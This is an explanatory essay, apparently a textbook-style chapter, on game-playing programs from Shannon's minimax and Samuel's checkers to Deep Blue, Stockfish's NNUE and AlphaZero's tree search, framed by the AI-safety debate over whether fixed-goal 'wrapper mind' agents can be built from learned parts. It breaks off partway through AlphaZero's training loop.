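# Game-playing programs from minimax to MuZero, and whether they show that fixed-goal agents can be built from learned parts

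## What a wrapper mind is, and why game programs bear on it

Programs that play chess, Go and similar board games mostly choose their moves by looking ahead. They work out positions that could follow from each available move, score them, and play the move that leads to the best one. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored positions with a formula that people had written. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, also searched explicitly for the best move but took its scores from a neural network that had learned by playing against itself.

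Much writing on the dangers of advanced AI assumes an agent whose learned abilities all serve one goal that nothing inside the agent can revise. A program such as AlphaZero combines learned parts with an explicit search for the winning move. Whether it proves that people can build such an agent depends on what kind of agent these writers have in mind and on which part of the program one takes to hold its goal.

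### The wrapper mind

The name "wrapper mind" comes from *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022), by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist. A wrapper mind pursues a single final goal for its own sake. The goal is part of the agent's structure, so the agent's internal workings never change it on their own. The agent's outermost process, the loop inside which everything else runs, optimises for that goal, or at least the agent behaves as though it does. This loop selects which abilities to use and how to use them, but nothing the agent learns in using them can change the goal.

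Of these features, the fixed goal is the one that sets a wrapper mind apart from a person. A child may love spaceships at eight, astronautical engineering at eighteen and the theory of spin glasses at thirty, and this is normal. A wrapper mind, as nostalgebraist describes it, would have the abilities of the thirty-year-old but use them to pursue the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship. It might well come to understand that the idea was naive, but it would go on pursuing it.

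Some agents are hard to classify under this definition. Darcey, a commenter on nostalgebraist's essay, imagined an agent with a fixed instruction to maximise paperclips that has to learn from people what a paperclip is. If people started clipping thicker stacks of paper, the agent would start making bigger clips. The instruction would stay the same but what it refers to would change, so whether the agent is a wrapper mind depends on which of these counts as its goal. Game programs raise a similar question, because the rules fix what counts as a win but a trained network estimates how close a position is to one.

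nostalgebraist's own illustration uses chess, and it makes trouble for the quick argument from AlphaZero. Suppose that a wrapper mind with some quite different final goal, such as making paperclips, is also good at chess. While it plays, it may run an internal routine that optimises for winning. The routine accounts for the strong play, since a desire for paperclips contains no advice about how to win at chess. Winning is therefore a sub-goal, the routine is one capability among many, and the wrapper lies outside it, settling whether to play chess at all. nostalgebraist treats much broader skills, such as planning or working out what other people think, in the same way.

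On that picture a chess program looks like something a wrapper mind might contain, but if a program only plays chess, no further layer surrounds the routine and winning is its outermost goal. nostalgebraist grants this in a footnote, counting AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo, when they run with their search procedure, among the rare wrapper minds that people have made on purpose. nostalgebraist adds that their networks play well without the search, and takes this as a sign that wrapper minds are not inevitable.

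### A small game

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to show what the search and the network each do. A position is the state of the board and whose turn it is, and a move turns one position into the next. The game tree consists of all the positions reachable from the current one, branching at each legal move. If rotations and mirror images count as the same, noughts and crosses has 765 positions and 26,830 possible games. The final outcome is the win, draw or loss that the rules assign when a game ends, which can be written as +1, 0 or −1 from one player's point of view.

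When X holds two opposite corners, O holds the centre, and O is to move, six squares are empty, two corners and four edges. If O takes a corner, X must take the last corner to block O's line through the centre, which gives X two open lines at once. O can close only one of them, so X wins. If O takes an edge, X again has to block, and the game is a draw with careful play.

A policy is a rule or network that gives a probability to each possible move. A beginner who picks at random has a policy of 1/6 for every square here, whereas a player who knows the trap might give 1/4 to each edge and nothing to the corners. The value of a position is its expected final outcome, which depends on the policy used to continue play. If both sides play perfectly after this one move, the position's value to O is (4/6 × 0) + (2/6 × −1) = −1/3 under the beginner's policy and 0 under the informed policy.

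A program can learn values from experience. It might keep a table with an entry for every position, set all the unfinished ones to 0, and play many games, choosing mostly the moves that lead to the highest entries. After each such move it shifts the entry for the earlier position, V(s), a little way towards the entry for the later one, V(s′):

V(s) ← V(s) + α [V(s′) − V(s)]

Here α is a small fraction. With α = 0.1, a position valued at 0 that leads straight to a win rises to 0.1, and in later games some of that gain passes back to earlier positions. Against an opponent who always plays the same way, and with α shrinking suitably over time, the table settles on the true value of each position, assuming the learner plays its best.

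Chess has far too many positions to list in a table, and its game tree is far too big to search to the end. A chess program therefore needs an evaluation function, which scores an unfinished position as a stand-in for its unknown outcome. A learned evaluation function that predicts the final outcome, or the total future reward in tasks that give rewards along the way, is usually called a value function. A neural network can replace the table, and *Simulation-based search* classes AlphaZero among planning methods that do this.

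### An objective and a world model

Beren Millidge, who worked on these questions at the AI safety company Conjecture, has written out the fixed-goal agent as a few lines of pseudocode under the name WrapperMind. It is a bare version of what one can call an objective-plus-world-model agent, which predicts the results of possible actions with a model, scores them by an objective, and takes the best-scoring one. The program repeats these steps without end:

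1. Take in an observation.
2. Update the current estimate of the state of the world.
3. Propose a set of possible plans.
4. With the world model, predict the course of events that each plan would bring about.
5. Score each predicted course of events with the utility function, which is where the objective sits.
6. Carry out the plan with the highest score.

If s is the estimated state, P(s) the set of plans, M the world model and U the utility function, the agent picks

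p* = argmax over p in P(s) of U(M(s, p)).

In noughts and crosses, the observation is the board, M is the rules plus some assumption about how the opponent replies, and U is the final outcome. The loop has all the features of a wrapper mind. There is one U, no step in the loop writes to it, the loop is the outermost process, and U returns only a number. This holds only if U is hard-coded and no larger process contains the loop. In a paperclip maker that also plays chess, for example, a larger process would contain it. Millidge wrote the sketch to criticise it. It assumes a function that can score any state of the world, and although the rules of a board game supply such a function for the game, the world at large does not supply one.

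The formula doesn't tie U to M or to the way the agent proposes plans. U can be replaced with any utility function that accepts the model's predictions, without changing the rest of the agent. For example, noughts and crosses has a "misère" version in which the player who gets three in a row loses. The game tree is the same, so a program that searches to the end of the game can play this version as well as the original if +1 and −1 are swapped at the ends of the tree.

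The orthogonality thesis is a more general form of the idea that goals and abilities can vary independently like this. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, defines it as the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. A stronger version holds that pursuing a strange goal brings no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. For example, if aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble thinking about how to make a great many paperclips.

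Millidge (2023), in *Orthogonality is expensive*, distinguishes two meanings of orthogonality. Orthogonality in design means that engineers could build an agent for any goal they liked. Orthogonality at runtime means that a finished agent could switch goals while operating, as the searching program does when it changes to the misère game. A wrapper mind does not strictly need runtime orthogonality, since its goal never changes. But the argument from game programs relies on something close to it to get from "this design pursues winning at Go" to "this design would pursue any goal put in the slot". How far that inference holds for a program with learned parts depends on what the parts learned.

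### Direct and amortised optimisation

The clearest vocabulary for this comes from Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. Direct optimisation works out the best action afresh for each case. In the position above, a direct optimiser playing O would run through the ways of filling the six empty squares, of which there are at most 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 (fewer, since many games end early), and pick the move with the best result. Amortised optimisation uses a learned mapping from cases to answers. Someone first gathers many cases with good answers and fits a function to them, and after that each new case costs only one pass through the function. The word is an accountant's: a large cost at the start, spread over a great many cheap uses. For a game, the two come to

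direct: a*(s) = argmax over a of Q(s, a), worked out anew for each position s

amortised: θ* = argmin over θ of Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(sᵢ), aᵢ), after which the program plays f_θ*(s)

where Q(s, a) is the result that the search finds for move a, f_θ is a function with adjustable parameters θ, the pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ) are positions with good moves for them, and ℓ measures how far the function's answer lies from the good move.

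In 1961 the British researcher Donald Michie and his colleague Roger Chambers built an amortised player out of 304 matchboxes. Each box stood for one position in noughts and crosses and held coloured beads, one colour for each square. To choose the machine's move, the operator shook the box for the current position and played the colour that rolled to the front. After a win, the operator returned each bead played to its box and added three more of the same colour. After a draw, the operator returned each bead and added one more, and after a loss, the operator kept the beads out. Michie played the best strategy throughout, and after about twenty games he and the machine were drawing consistently.

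The machine never looked ahead. The aim of winning existed only in the operator's rule for adding and removing beads. If the operator switched to the misère game, the boxes would keep favouring the squares that used to win, and the machine would need new training. *Orthogonality is expensive* makes the same point about learned policies. A policy trained for one reward may do very badly under another, because its weights hold answers that suit the first reward and contain no separate planner that could be given the second. Engineers accept this because planning in full at every step takes so much more computation. Millidge concludes that an agent whose goal can be swapped perfectly is at one end of a trade-off, and is not the design one should expect by default.

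With unlimited computation, a direct optimiser finds the best answer, and as its computation increases it may do things quite unlike anything it did before. An amortised optimiser with unlimited computation finds the best summary of its training data, so its behaviour is likely to stay near what the data covered. A chess program that only searches needs the rules and an enormous amount of computation, while a purely amortised one would need to see millions of games.

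Strong planning programs nearly always combine the two, and Millidge gives AlphaGo as an example. Its learned policy suggests which moves to search first, and its learned value function lets the search stop before the end of the game. In such a program, the rules still define winning, but most of the numbers that the search compares come from a network that learned them for one goal, so U is no longer a single hand-written function at the end of the loop.

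### Two claims

People who cite game programs in arguments about AI may be making either of two claims. The weaker claim is that engineers can build an agent in which a fixed goal steers learned abilities. The stronger is that training tends to produce such agents whether or not anyone sets out to build them. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes a similar mistake, inferring that an unfriendly AI is likely or even certain because it is theoretically possible.

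An exchange under nostalgebraist's essay shows what is disputed in the weaker claim. A commenter, lc, proposed an endless loop that asks an oracle which action would lead to the most paperclips and then performs it. The AI researcher Quintin Pope agreed that anyone with such an oracle could easily build the wrapper, but he doubted that the oracle would be easy to get. He thinks a system trained to be good at pursuing many goals will end up actually having many goals, and that replacing those with a single chosen goal is not trivial. A game program is a good test of this because one can inspect what its programmers wrote and what training supplied.

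*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* bases its argument for the stronger claim on how training works. It argues that every known process for producing intelligent things makes small local changes according to some outer standard. Such a process favours minds that already act as the next correction would have made them act, and the surest way for a mind to do that is to absorb the standard and pursue it. The essay predicts only a push towards wrapper minds, not clean examples of them, and it doesn't estimate how strong the push is. Against this, nostalgebraist observes that natural selection is also a process of this type, and it produced human beings, whose goals change over their lives. AlphaZero adds less here than one might hope, because its programmers wrote the search loop and training shaped only the network that the loop consults.

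## Minimax search and hand-written evaluation, from Shannon to Deep Blue

For most of the history of computer chess, people wrote both the search and the rules for scoring positions. Claude Shannon set out this design in 1950, and Deep Blue still largely followed it in 1997.

### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Minimax is a rule for choosing a move against an opponent who wants the opposite result. The program scores the positions at the end of its look-ahead, with higher scores better for itself. It then works backwards, choosing the highest score on its own turns and assuming the lowest on the opponent's turns.

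Suppose the program can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to positions scored 3 and 5, and the replies to B lead to positions scored 2 and 9.

value of A = min(3, 5) = 3

value of B = min(2, 9) = 2

best choice = max(3, 2) = 3, so the program plays A

The position scored 9 is the best in the tree, but the program can reach it only if the opponent blunders. To look further ahead, the program adds more alternating layers of max and min, one for each turn. Programmers call one turn by one player a ply, so this search is two ply deep.

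The program doesn't need all four scores. After finding that A guarantees 3, it turns to B and finds the reply worth 2. The opponent can now hold B to 2 or less, so B cannot beat A, and the program drops it without examining the reply worth 9. Alpha-beta pruning applies this test throughout the tree. It tracks two numbers: alpha, the score the program has already secured, and beta, the score the opponent can already hold it to. As soon as alpha reaches beta in some position, the program stops examining that position. The result is the same score that a full minimax search to the same depth would give.

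How much this saves depends on the order in which the program looks at moves. If it had looked at the 9 before the 2, or had started with B, it would have needed all four scores. In the best case, a tree with b moves in every position and a depth of d ply requires only

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

final positions instead of b^d. For the small example that is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. With 30 moves in every position and a depth of six ply, it is 53,999 positions instead of 729 million. Good ordering therefore lets a program search about twice as deep in the same time, and chess programs take trouble to look at the likeliest moves first.

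### Shannon's evaluation formula

Even with perfect pruning, a program cannot search a chess game to its end. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities and a game of 40 moves gives 10^120 lines of play. A machine that searched one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Perfect pruning reduces the number of lines to roughly its square root, which is still 10^60. Storing the right move for every position is also impractical, since Shannon estimated that there are about 10^43 positions.

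With perfect play, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. A program with an exact evaluation function, which returns the correct one of these three results, would need to look only one move ahead. Some games have a simple function of this sort. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, the player to move will lose against perfect play if, when the pile sizes are written in binary one above another, every column contains an even number of ones. Shannon thought that chess probably never would have such a function, because its rules are too arbitrary and complicated. A chess program therefore has to stop searching at some depth and use an approximate score.

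Shannon gave this example of an approximate score, from White's side:

score = 200 ΔK + 9 ΔQ + 5 ΔR + 3 (ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5 (ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1 ΔM + …

Each Δ is White's total minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P are the numbers of kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I are the numbers of doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are weaknesses in the pawn formation, and M is the number of legal moves. For example, if White has won a rook for a knight but has one more doubled pawn and eight fewer legal moves than Black, the score is 5 − 3 − 0.5 − 0.8 = +0.7, a small advantage for White.

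The piece values come from ordinary chess teaching, while Shannon described the weights of 0.5 and 0.1 as only a rough personal estimate. The king's value of 200 accounts for checkmate, which has to outweigh everything else, so any number larger than the rest of the sum would work. The terms are generalisations from experience, and Shannon thought a player could probably find a counterexample to any of them. An appendix lists other possible terms, such as rooks on open files and pieces tied down by guard duty, and leaves their weights to be found by experiment. Changing the weights would change the machine's style, and high values for positional weaknesses, for instance, would produce a cautious positional player.

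### Type A and type B strategies

The formula makes sense only in fairly quiet positions. If the search stops just after White has taken a queen and just before Black takes one back, the score includes a queen's advantage for White that will last only one move. Every program with a depth limit makes errors of this kind.

Shannon called a strategy type A if it examines every line of play to the same fixed depth. It is simple to program, but Shannon expected it to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side takes about 10^9 evaluations, so at a microsecond each the machine would need more than 16 minutes for a move and 10 hours for its half of a 40-move game. It would also stop at exactly three moves, even in the middle of an exchange or with a king in check.

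A type B strategy follows each line until the position is quiet, and Shannon suggested a minimum of two moves and a maximum of ten. It explores only moves that seem worthwhile, giving priority to checks, captures and threats, and becomes more selective as the line gets longer. Shannon was partly inspired by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had asked chess masters to think aloud about a position. In one such experiment the master considered 16 lines and 44 positions in all, compared with the billion positions a type A machine would examine. Shannon warned designers to allow for the risk that the program may discard an excellent move that looks bad, such as a piece sacrifice.

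Alan Turing and the economist David Champernowne devised a similar program that a person could carry out by hand. According to ChessBase's *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"*, the program gave a pawn 1 point, a knight 3, a bishop 3½, a rook 5 and a queen 10. It added the square root of the number of moves available to each of the larger pieces, counting a capture as two moves, and gave a bonus for defended pieces. It followed captures at least until no further capture was immediately possible, which is Shannon's idea of a quiet position. In the 1950 *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*, Turing recommended such "paper" machines to people without access to a computer, since they required only a chess set and perhaps pencil and paper.

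Every number in both designs came from someone's judgement about chess. Shannon saw this as the chief weakness, because such a machine would repeat its mistakes until a person improved the program. A second program might solve this by adjusting the weights based on game results, but Shannon did not find the methods known at the time very practical.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a working minimax program for checkers (draughts) that ran on an IBM computer. It always looked at least three ply ahead and kept going while captures were pending, up to 20 ply. It scored positions with a weighted sum, as in Shannon's formula. Samuel supplied 38 possible terms, and the program chose 16 of them at a time and set their weights itself.

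To do this it compared two scores for the same stretch of play:

1. It scored a position and stored the result.
2. After each side had moved, it searched ahead from the new position and worked back a minimax score.
3. It subtracted the stored score from the new one. A positive difference suggested that the earlier score had been too low, so that terms which had pushed it up deserved more weight and terms which had pulled it down deserved less. A negative difference suggested the reverse.
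4. For each term, it kept a running correlation between the sign of the term's contribution and the sign of the difference, and it set the weights from these correlations.

The program replaced any term that kept ranking last with one from the reserve list. Samuel reasoned that the quality of the scoring matters less the further the program looks ahead, so a score based on look-ahead can be used to correct one made without it, on the same principle as the noughts-and-crosses table. If the scores ever became perfect, scoring a position would be as good as searching to the end of the game.

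Because the program judged its own predictions, it could have settled on terms that never change and have nothing to do with good play, such as the number of squares on the board, and its predictions would always have come true. Samuel prevented this by fixing the sign and weight of one term, the one for being ahead in pieces. He counted its sign among the instructions that define the machine's task. With the sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving pieces away. The learned weights thus served an aim that the programmer had fixed.

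For practice, the program played against itself as Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights fixed during each game and copied Alpha's if Alpha won. If Alpha did badly too often, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero in case it was stuck. In the first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and its play was erratic, partly because weak moves by its opponent misled it. After some repairs, it won 18, lost four and drew six in a second series. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because a programming error had stopped Beta from updating for part of the second series.

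Samuel reported that eight to ten hours of machine time were enough for the program to play better than the person who wrote it. The program became a better-than-average player with a good middle game, but after 28 games it still could not win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel replaced the weighted sum with tables that captured interactions between terms, and made full use of alpha-beta pruning. The program improved greatly but still could not outplay checkers masters.

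### How Deep Blue searched

IBM's chess team relied much more on speed and on hand-written knowledge. Their machine grew out of ChipTest and Deep Thought, built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s. In 1988 Deep Thought, which searched about 700,000 positions a second, became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes the version that played Kasparov in 1997. That machine had 30 processors and 480 custom chess chips, each able to search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. One processor searched the first few levels of the game tree and passed the positions it reached to the others, which searched a few levels further and handed the last levels to the chips.

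In searches longer than a minute during the 1997 match, Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second. In three minutes it reached an average depth of about 12.2 ply, or roughly six moves by each side, counting only the depth to which it examined every line. At 30 moves per position, a plain minimax search to 12 ply would have had to score about 5 × 10^17 positions, which would take more than 130 years at that speed. Alpha-beta pruning made this depth possible, and it works best when strong moves are searched first. To find a good order with little computation, each chip looked first at captures, starting with low-value pieces taking high-value ones, and then at other moves, starting with those near the centre.

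Deep Blue combined Shannon's two strategies. Campbell and colleagues wanted it to search every line to a guaranteed minimum depth to guard against simple errors, so they made little use of methods that discard moves early. They also wanted it to search much deeper on the lines that mattered, because Deep Thought had lost a correspondence game to the American master Mike Valvo, who had clearly searched deeper, and because Kasparov was known for complicated attacks.

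The extra depth went to sequences in which one side's threat leaves the other with only one good reply. Suppose that White has an unstoppable winning threat but Black can first give a series of checks, each requiring an exact answer. A search with a fixed depth may run out during the checks and never see White win. The ideal remedy would be to extend the search by two ply for every such pair of moves, which would replace what the pair used up, but then the search would practically never finish. Campbell and colleagues instead designed a system of credit:

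- A forcing move and its forced reply earned somewhat less than two ply of credit, for example 1.75, and less still if the reply was not strictly forced.
- The machine deepened the search only when a line had built up enough credit, so an isolated check had no effect but a run of them did.
- Each side had its own account, and when one side spent credit the other gave up an equal amount.

A move counted as forced only if it scored better than every alternative by some margin (or nearly every alternative, in a looser version of the rule). All this reduced search depth on ordinary lines by about two ply, a tradeoff the team thought worthwhile.

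### What people wrote and what data supplied

Shannon's formula had about a dozen terms, and Deep Blue's evaluation function had over 8,000. Some were as simple as a given piece standing on a given square. Others concerned king safety, pawn structure, pins, trapped pieces or control of open lines. The chip computed the largest and easiest terms in a single clock cycle. For a more exact score, it scanned the board column by column to compute the rest.

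In software, every extra evaluation term slows the search. Deep Blue avoided this by evaluating positions in hardware, which took the same time however many features mattered. The weights remained adjustable, but nobody could add a feature once the chip existed. An earlier machine, Deep Thought 2, could not recognise bishops on opposite colours, which make a draw much more likely, and the team's software patch for this slowed the whole system.

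People wrote all the features. The 1996 version of Deep Blue had about 6,400 and lost to Kasparov 4 to 2. The team concluded that its search was good enough and spent most of the following year on the evaluation function, adding features to address problems seen in the Kasparov games and in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

They also set most of the weights by hand, with some help from two automated methods. One was hill climbing, which adjusts a weight a little at a time and keeps the changes that help. If a weight failed to settle, the team took this as a sign that the feature needed rethinking, and they revised several features for this reason, including the one for mobility. The other was comparison training, a method developed by Gerald Tesauro at IBM, which the team used on weights for king safety. It fits the weights so that the moves strong players chose score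 higher than the alternatives they rejected.

Human games also shaped Deep Blue's openings, separately from the evaluation. Grandmasters, chiefly Benjamin, put together a book of about 4,000 opening positions with recommended moves. When the game left the book, Deep Blue drew on a database of 700,000 grandmaster games. It gave a bonus to moves that strong players had often chosen and done well with, but the search could still overrule the bonus. For the endgame, it had databases giving the exact result of every position with five or fewer pieces and of some with six. These were computed by working backwards from the rules, without using human judgement or game statistics.

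Apart from the opening statistics and some of the weights, little in Deep Blue came from data. In May 1997 it beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. A one-point margin over six games is weak evidence of which was stronger, but the result was enough to show that hand-written evaluation and fast search could reach the level of a world champion.

It is hard to say how much search and evaluation each contributed to Deep Blue's success. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, name the deeper searches that faster hardware allowed as a key reason for it, but note that deeper minimax search leads to worse choices in some artificial games. Between the two Kasparov matches, the Deep Blue team improved the evaluation and more than doubled the number of chips, so comparing the matches doesn't show how much each change helped.

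### Stockfish replaces its evaluation function

Stockfish, an open-source chess program developed by volunteers, provided a cleaner comparison in 2020. It ran an alpha-beta search over a "classical" evaluation function, which experts had written in terms of chess concepts and the developers had tuned by playing very large numbers of test games. The program was already far stronger than any human player. The developers estimated that Stockfish 11, released early in 2020, could match the human world champion on an ordinary four-core processor with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time.

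On 6 August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a second evaluation function, a small neural network of a type called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"). According to *Stockfish NNUE*, Yu Nasu introduced the type in 2018 for shogi (Japanese chess), and Hisayori Noda brought it to Stockfish in 2019. A network used inside an alpha-beta search must be fast, because the search has to score millions of positions a second. A move changes only one or two pieces, so most of each first-layer sum stays the same. The program subtracts the contribution of a piece on its old square, adds the contribution for its new one, and recomputes only the small layers that follow.

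The network learned from millions of positions, each paired with its score from a search of moderate depth. Samuel had also wanted a score computed without look-ahead to match one computed with it. This training is amortised optimisation in Millidge's sense, because it compresses the results of many searches into the network. The alpha-beta search then uses the network's scores for the positions at the ends of its own lines.

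The developers could switch between the two evaluation functions in one program, so they could test the change almost in isolation. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports 60,000 fast games, of which the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. It scored 63 per cent, an advantage of about 93 points on the Elo scale, a rating system in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. A second test, with longer thinking times and eight processor threads, gave an advantage of 89 points. In both tests the program kept its search, and the gain came from better scores for the positions at the ends of the lines it searched.

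The network took over in stages:

| Release | Change to the evaluation |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 12 (2020) | First release with the network, which still runs on ordinary processors |
| Stockfish 14 (2021) | Better network, after a collaboration with the team behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program on AlphaZero's model |
| Stockfish 16.1 (2024) | Developers remove the hand-written evaluation altogether |
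| Stockfish 18 (2026) | Network receives information about which pieces are under threat |
| Stockfish 19 (2026) | Network trains on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a Leela network |

NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates the last of these to 5 September 2026, and Stockfish's developers measured a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18. The training scores now come from a much larger network, used in a program with a different kind of search, and Stockfish's evaluation learns to imitate that network's judgements. People still write Stockfish's search and refine it by testing. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish examines more than 500 million positions a second, about four times Deep Blue's average.

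Stockfish remains the strongest chess program in 2026. Between January and April it won the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the main contest between chess programs, by 59 to 41 against a newcomer, Reckless. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* counts this as its twelfth season title in a row. Reckless also scores positions with a small, efficiently updatable network, and release notes collected in *New engine releases & news H1 2026* (2026) list it with Stockfish among the programs that have adopted the inputs for threatened pieces. Leela Chess Zero, the runner-up in each of the previous six seasons, did not reach the final.

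## AlphaZero: a learned value function joined to search

Stockfish gained a learned evaluation in 2020, long after learned evaluations had worked in other games. In the early 1990s, a backgammon program that used one came close to the best human players. By 2017, DeepMind had a single algorithm that learned chess, Go and shogi entirely by self-play, meaning it trained on games it played against itself.

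### From TD-Gammon to AlphaGo Zero

The backgammon program was TD-Gammon, by Gerald Tesauro, whose comparison training method the Deep Blue team later used. Deep search is impractical in backgammon because each turn has 21 different dice rolls with about 20 legal moves for each, which makes several hundred branches per ply (Tesauro 1995, *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*). The program therefore had to judge positions well. Its neural network scored the position after each legal move, and the program played the move with the best score.

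Tesauro trained the network in the same way as the noughts-and-crosses table, except that each correction also applied to earlier positions, shrinking by a constant factor with each move back. The weights began at random, so the first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, where a normal game takes 50 or 60. After 200,000 games, a network that received only the positions of the pieces played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. With Neurogammon's hand-made features added, TD-Gammon played better than every previous program. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Forty games is a small sample for a game with dice, but Robertie also judged the program nearly equal to the best human players.

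Go held out for longer. A position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150, against 35 and 80 in chess, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) adds that nobody managed to find successful rules of thumb for the game. The best Go programs instead estimated a position's value with rollouts: they played the game out many times with quick, partly random moves and averaged the results. DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the rollouts and added neural networks. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe four learned parts:

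- A policy network learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions played on an online Go server. It predicted 57 per cent of moves correctly.
- A much simpler policy chose the moves in rollouts. It predicted only 24 per cent correctly but took 2 microseconds a move instead of 3 milliseconds.
- A second policy network started as a copy of the first and improved by playing against earlier versions of itself.
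- A value network learned to predict the winner when the second policy network played both sides.

The value network memorised game results when DeepMind trained it on complete human games, because successive positions are nearly alike and share one result. Training on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, largely solved this. The search scored a position by averaging the value network's estimate and the result of a rollout. Its policy prior came from the network trained to imitate human players, although the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues presume this worked better because people consider a wide range of promising moves, whereas self-play training settles on one.

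AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one (VentureBeat, 2018).

In 2017, AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and the rollouts and merged the policy and value networks into one. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that after three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It ran on four tensor processing units (TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks), while the older program used 48. After 40 days of training, a larger AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. That match is the better test of how much human games helped, because Master used much the same algorithm but with human data and hand-made features. DeepMind also trained a network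 of the same design to copy expert moves. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player beat it within a day of training.

AlphaZero made few other changes to AlphaGo Zero. It predicts the expected outcome of a game instead of the probability of a win, because chess and shogi games can be drawn. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it does not exploit the symmetry of the Go board.

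### One simulation of the search

AlphaZero chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows the game tree one path at a time and returns most often to moves that look promising. Its network takes in the board as a stack of grids and returns two things: a probability for every move, and a value v between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and +1 (a certain win). For each move in the tree the program stores three numbers. P is the policy prior, N is the number of times the search has taken the move, and Q is the average value of the positions it reached by doing so. Each path, or simulation, has four steps:

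1. *Select.* Starting from the current position, the program takes the move with the highest selection score, then does the same in the next position, choosing for the opponent on the opponent's turns. It stops at a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. *Expand.* It adds this position to the tree and lists the legal moves, each with N = 0 and Q = 0.
3. *Evaluate.* One pass through the network supplies the priors for those moves and the value v of the position. If the game has ended, the final outcome takes the place of v.
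4. *Back up.* The program carries the value back along the path. For every move on it, N rises by one and Q becomes the new average. The value changes sign at each ply, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

The selection score of a move a is

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(a))

where ΣN is the number of visits to all the moves from that position. Q rewards moves that have turned out well so far. The other term is a bonus for moves that the network favours and the search has neglected, and it shrinks as N(a) grows. In DeepMind's published pseudocode, which erenon (2018) reposted as *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero*, the constant c starts at 1.25 and rises very slowly with the number of visits, reaching about 1.29 after 800.

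Suppose that the search has made ten visits from a position with five legal moves, and c = 1.25:

| Move | Q | P | N | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.6 | 8 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Each of the other three | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The network gave the first move six times the probability of the second, and the search has visited it four times as often. But the second move has the higher Q so far, and the next simulation goes there. If that simulation reaches an even position, with a value of 0, the second move's Q falls to 0.20 and its score to 0.30. The other moves' bonuses have grown slightly, and the following simulation goes to one of the unvisited moves, whose score is now 0.41.

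Q is an average, whereas Deep Blue and Stockfish use minimax. An average would be a poor guide if the search spread its visits evenly. In the earlier minimax example, the move with replies worth 2 and 9 would average 5.5 and beat the move with replies worth 3 and 5, although a sensible opponent would choose the 2. MCTS avoids this because it picks the opponent's replies by the same rule, from the opponent's side, so most visits go to the reply worth 2 and the average falls towards it. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the first paper on AlphaZero, argue that averaging also suits a neural network, since the network's errors tend to cancel over many positions, while minimax passes the largest error up to the root.

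When the simulations run out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average score, because a high average over two visits is weak evidence. A move can gather hundreds of visits only if its score holds up as its bonus shrinks.

### The training loop

AlphaZero starts with random weights and no example games, but it does have the rules. The search uses them to work out the position after each move, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. DeepMind also used them to lay out the network's inputs and outputs, such as the 4,672 moves that its chess version can represent. Training then repeats one cycle:

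1. The program plays games against itself with the latest network, running 800 simulations for each move. In the first 30 moves of a game it picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, to vary the games. It also mixes random noise into the priors at the root, so that the search sometimes tries moves the network would ignore.
2. For each position it stores the search's visit shares, π, and the final outcome, z, from the point of view of the player to move.
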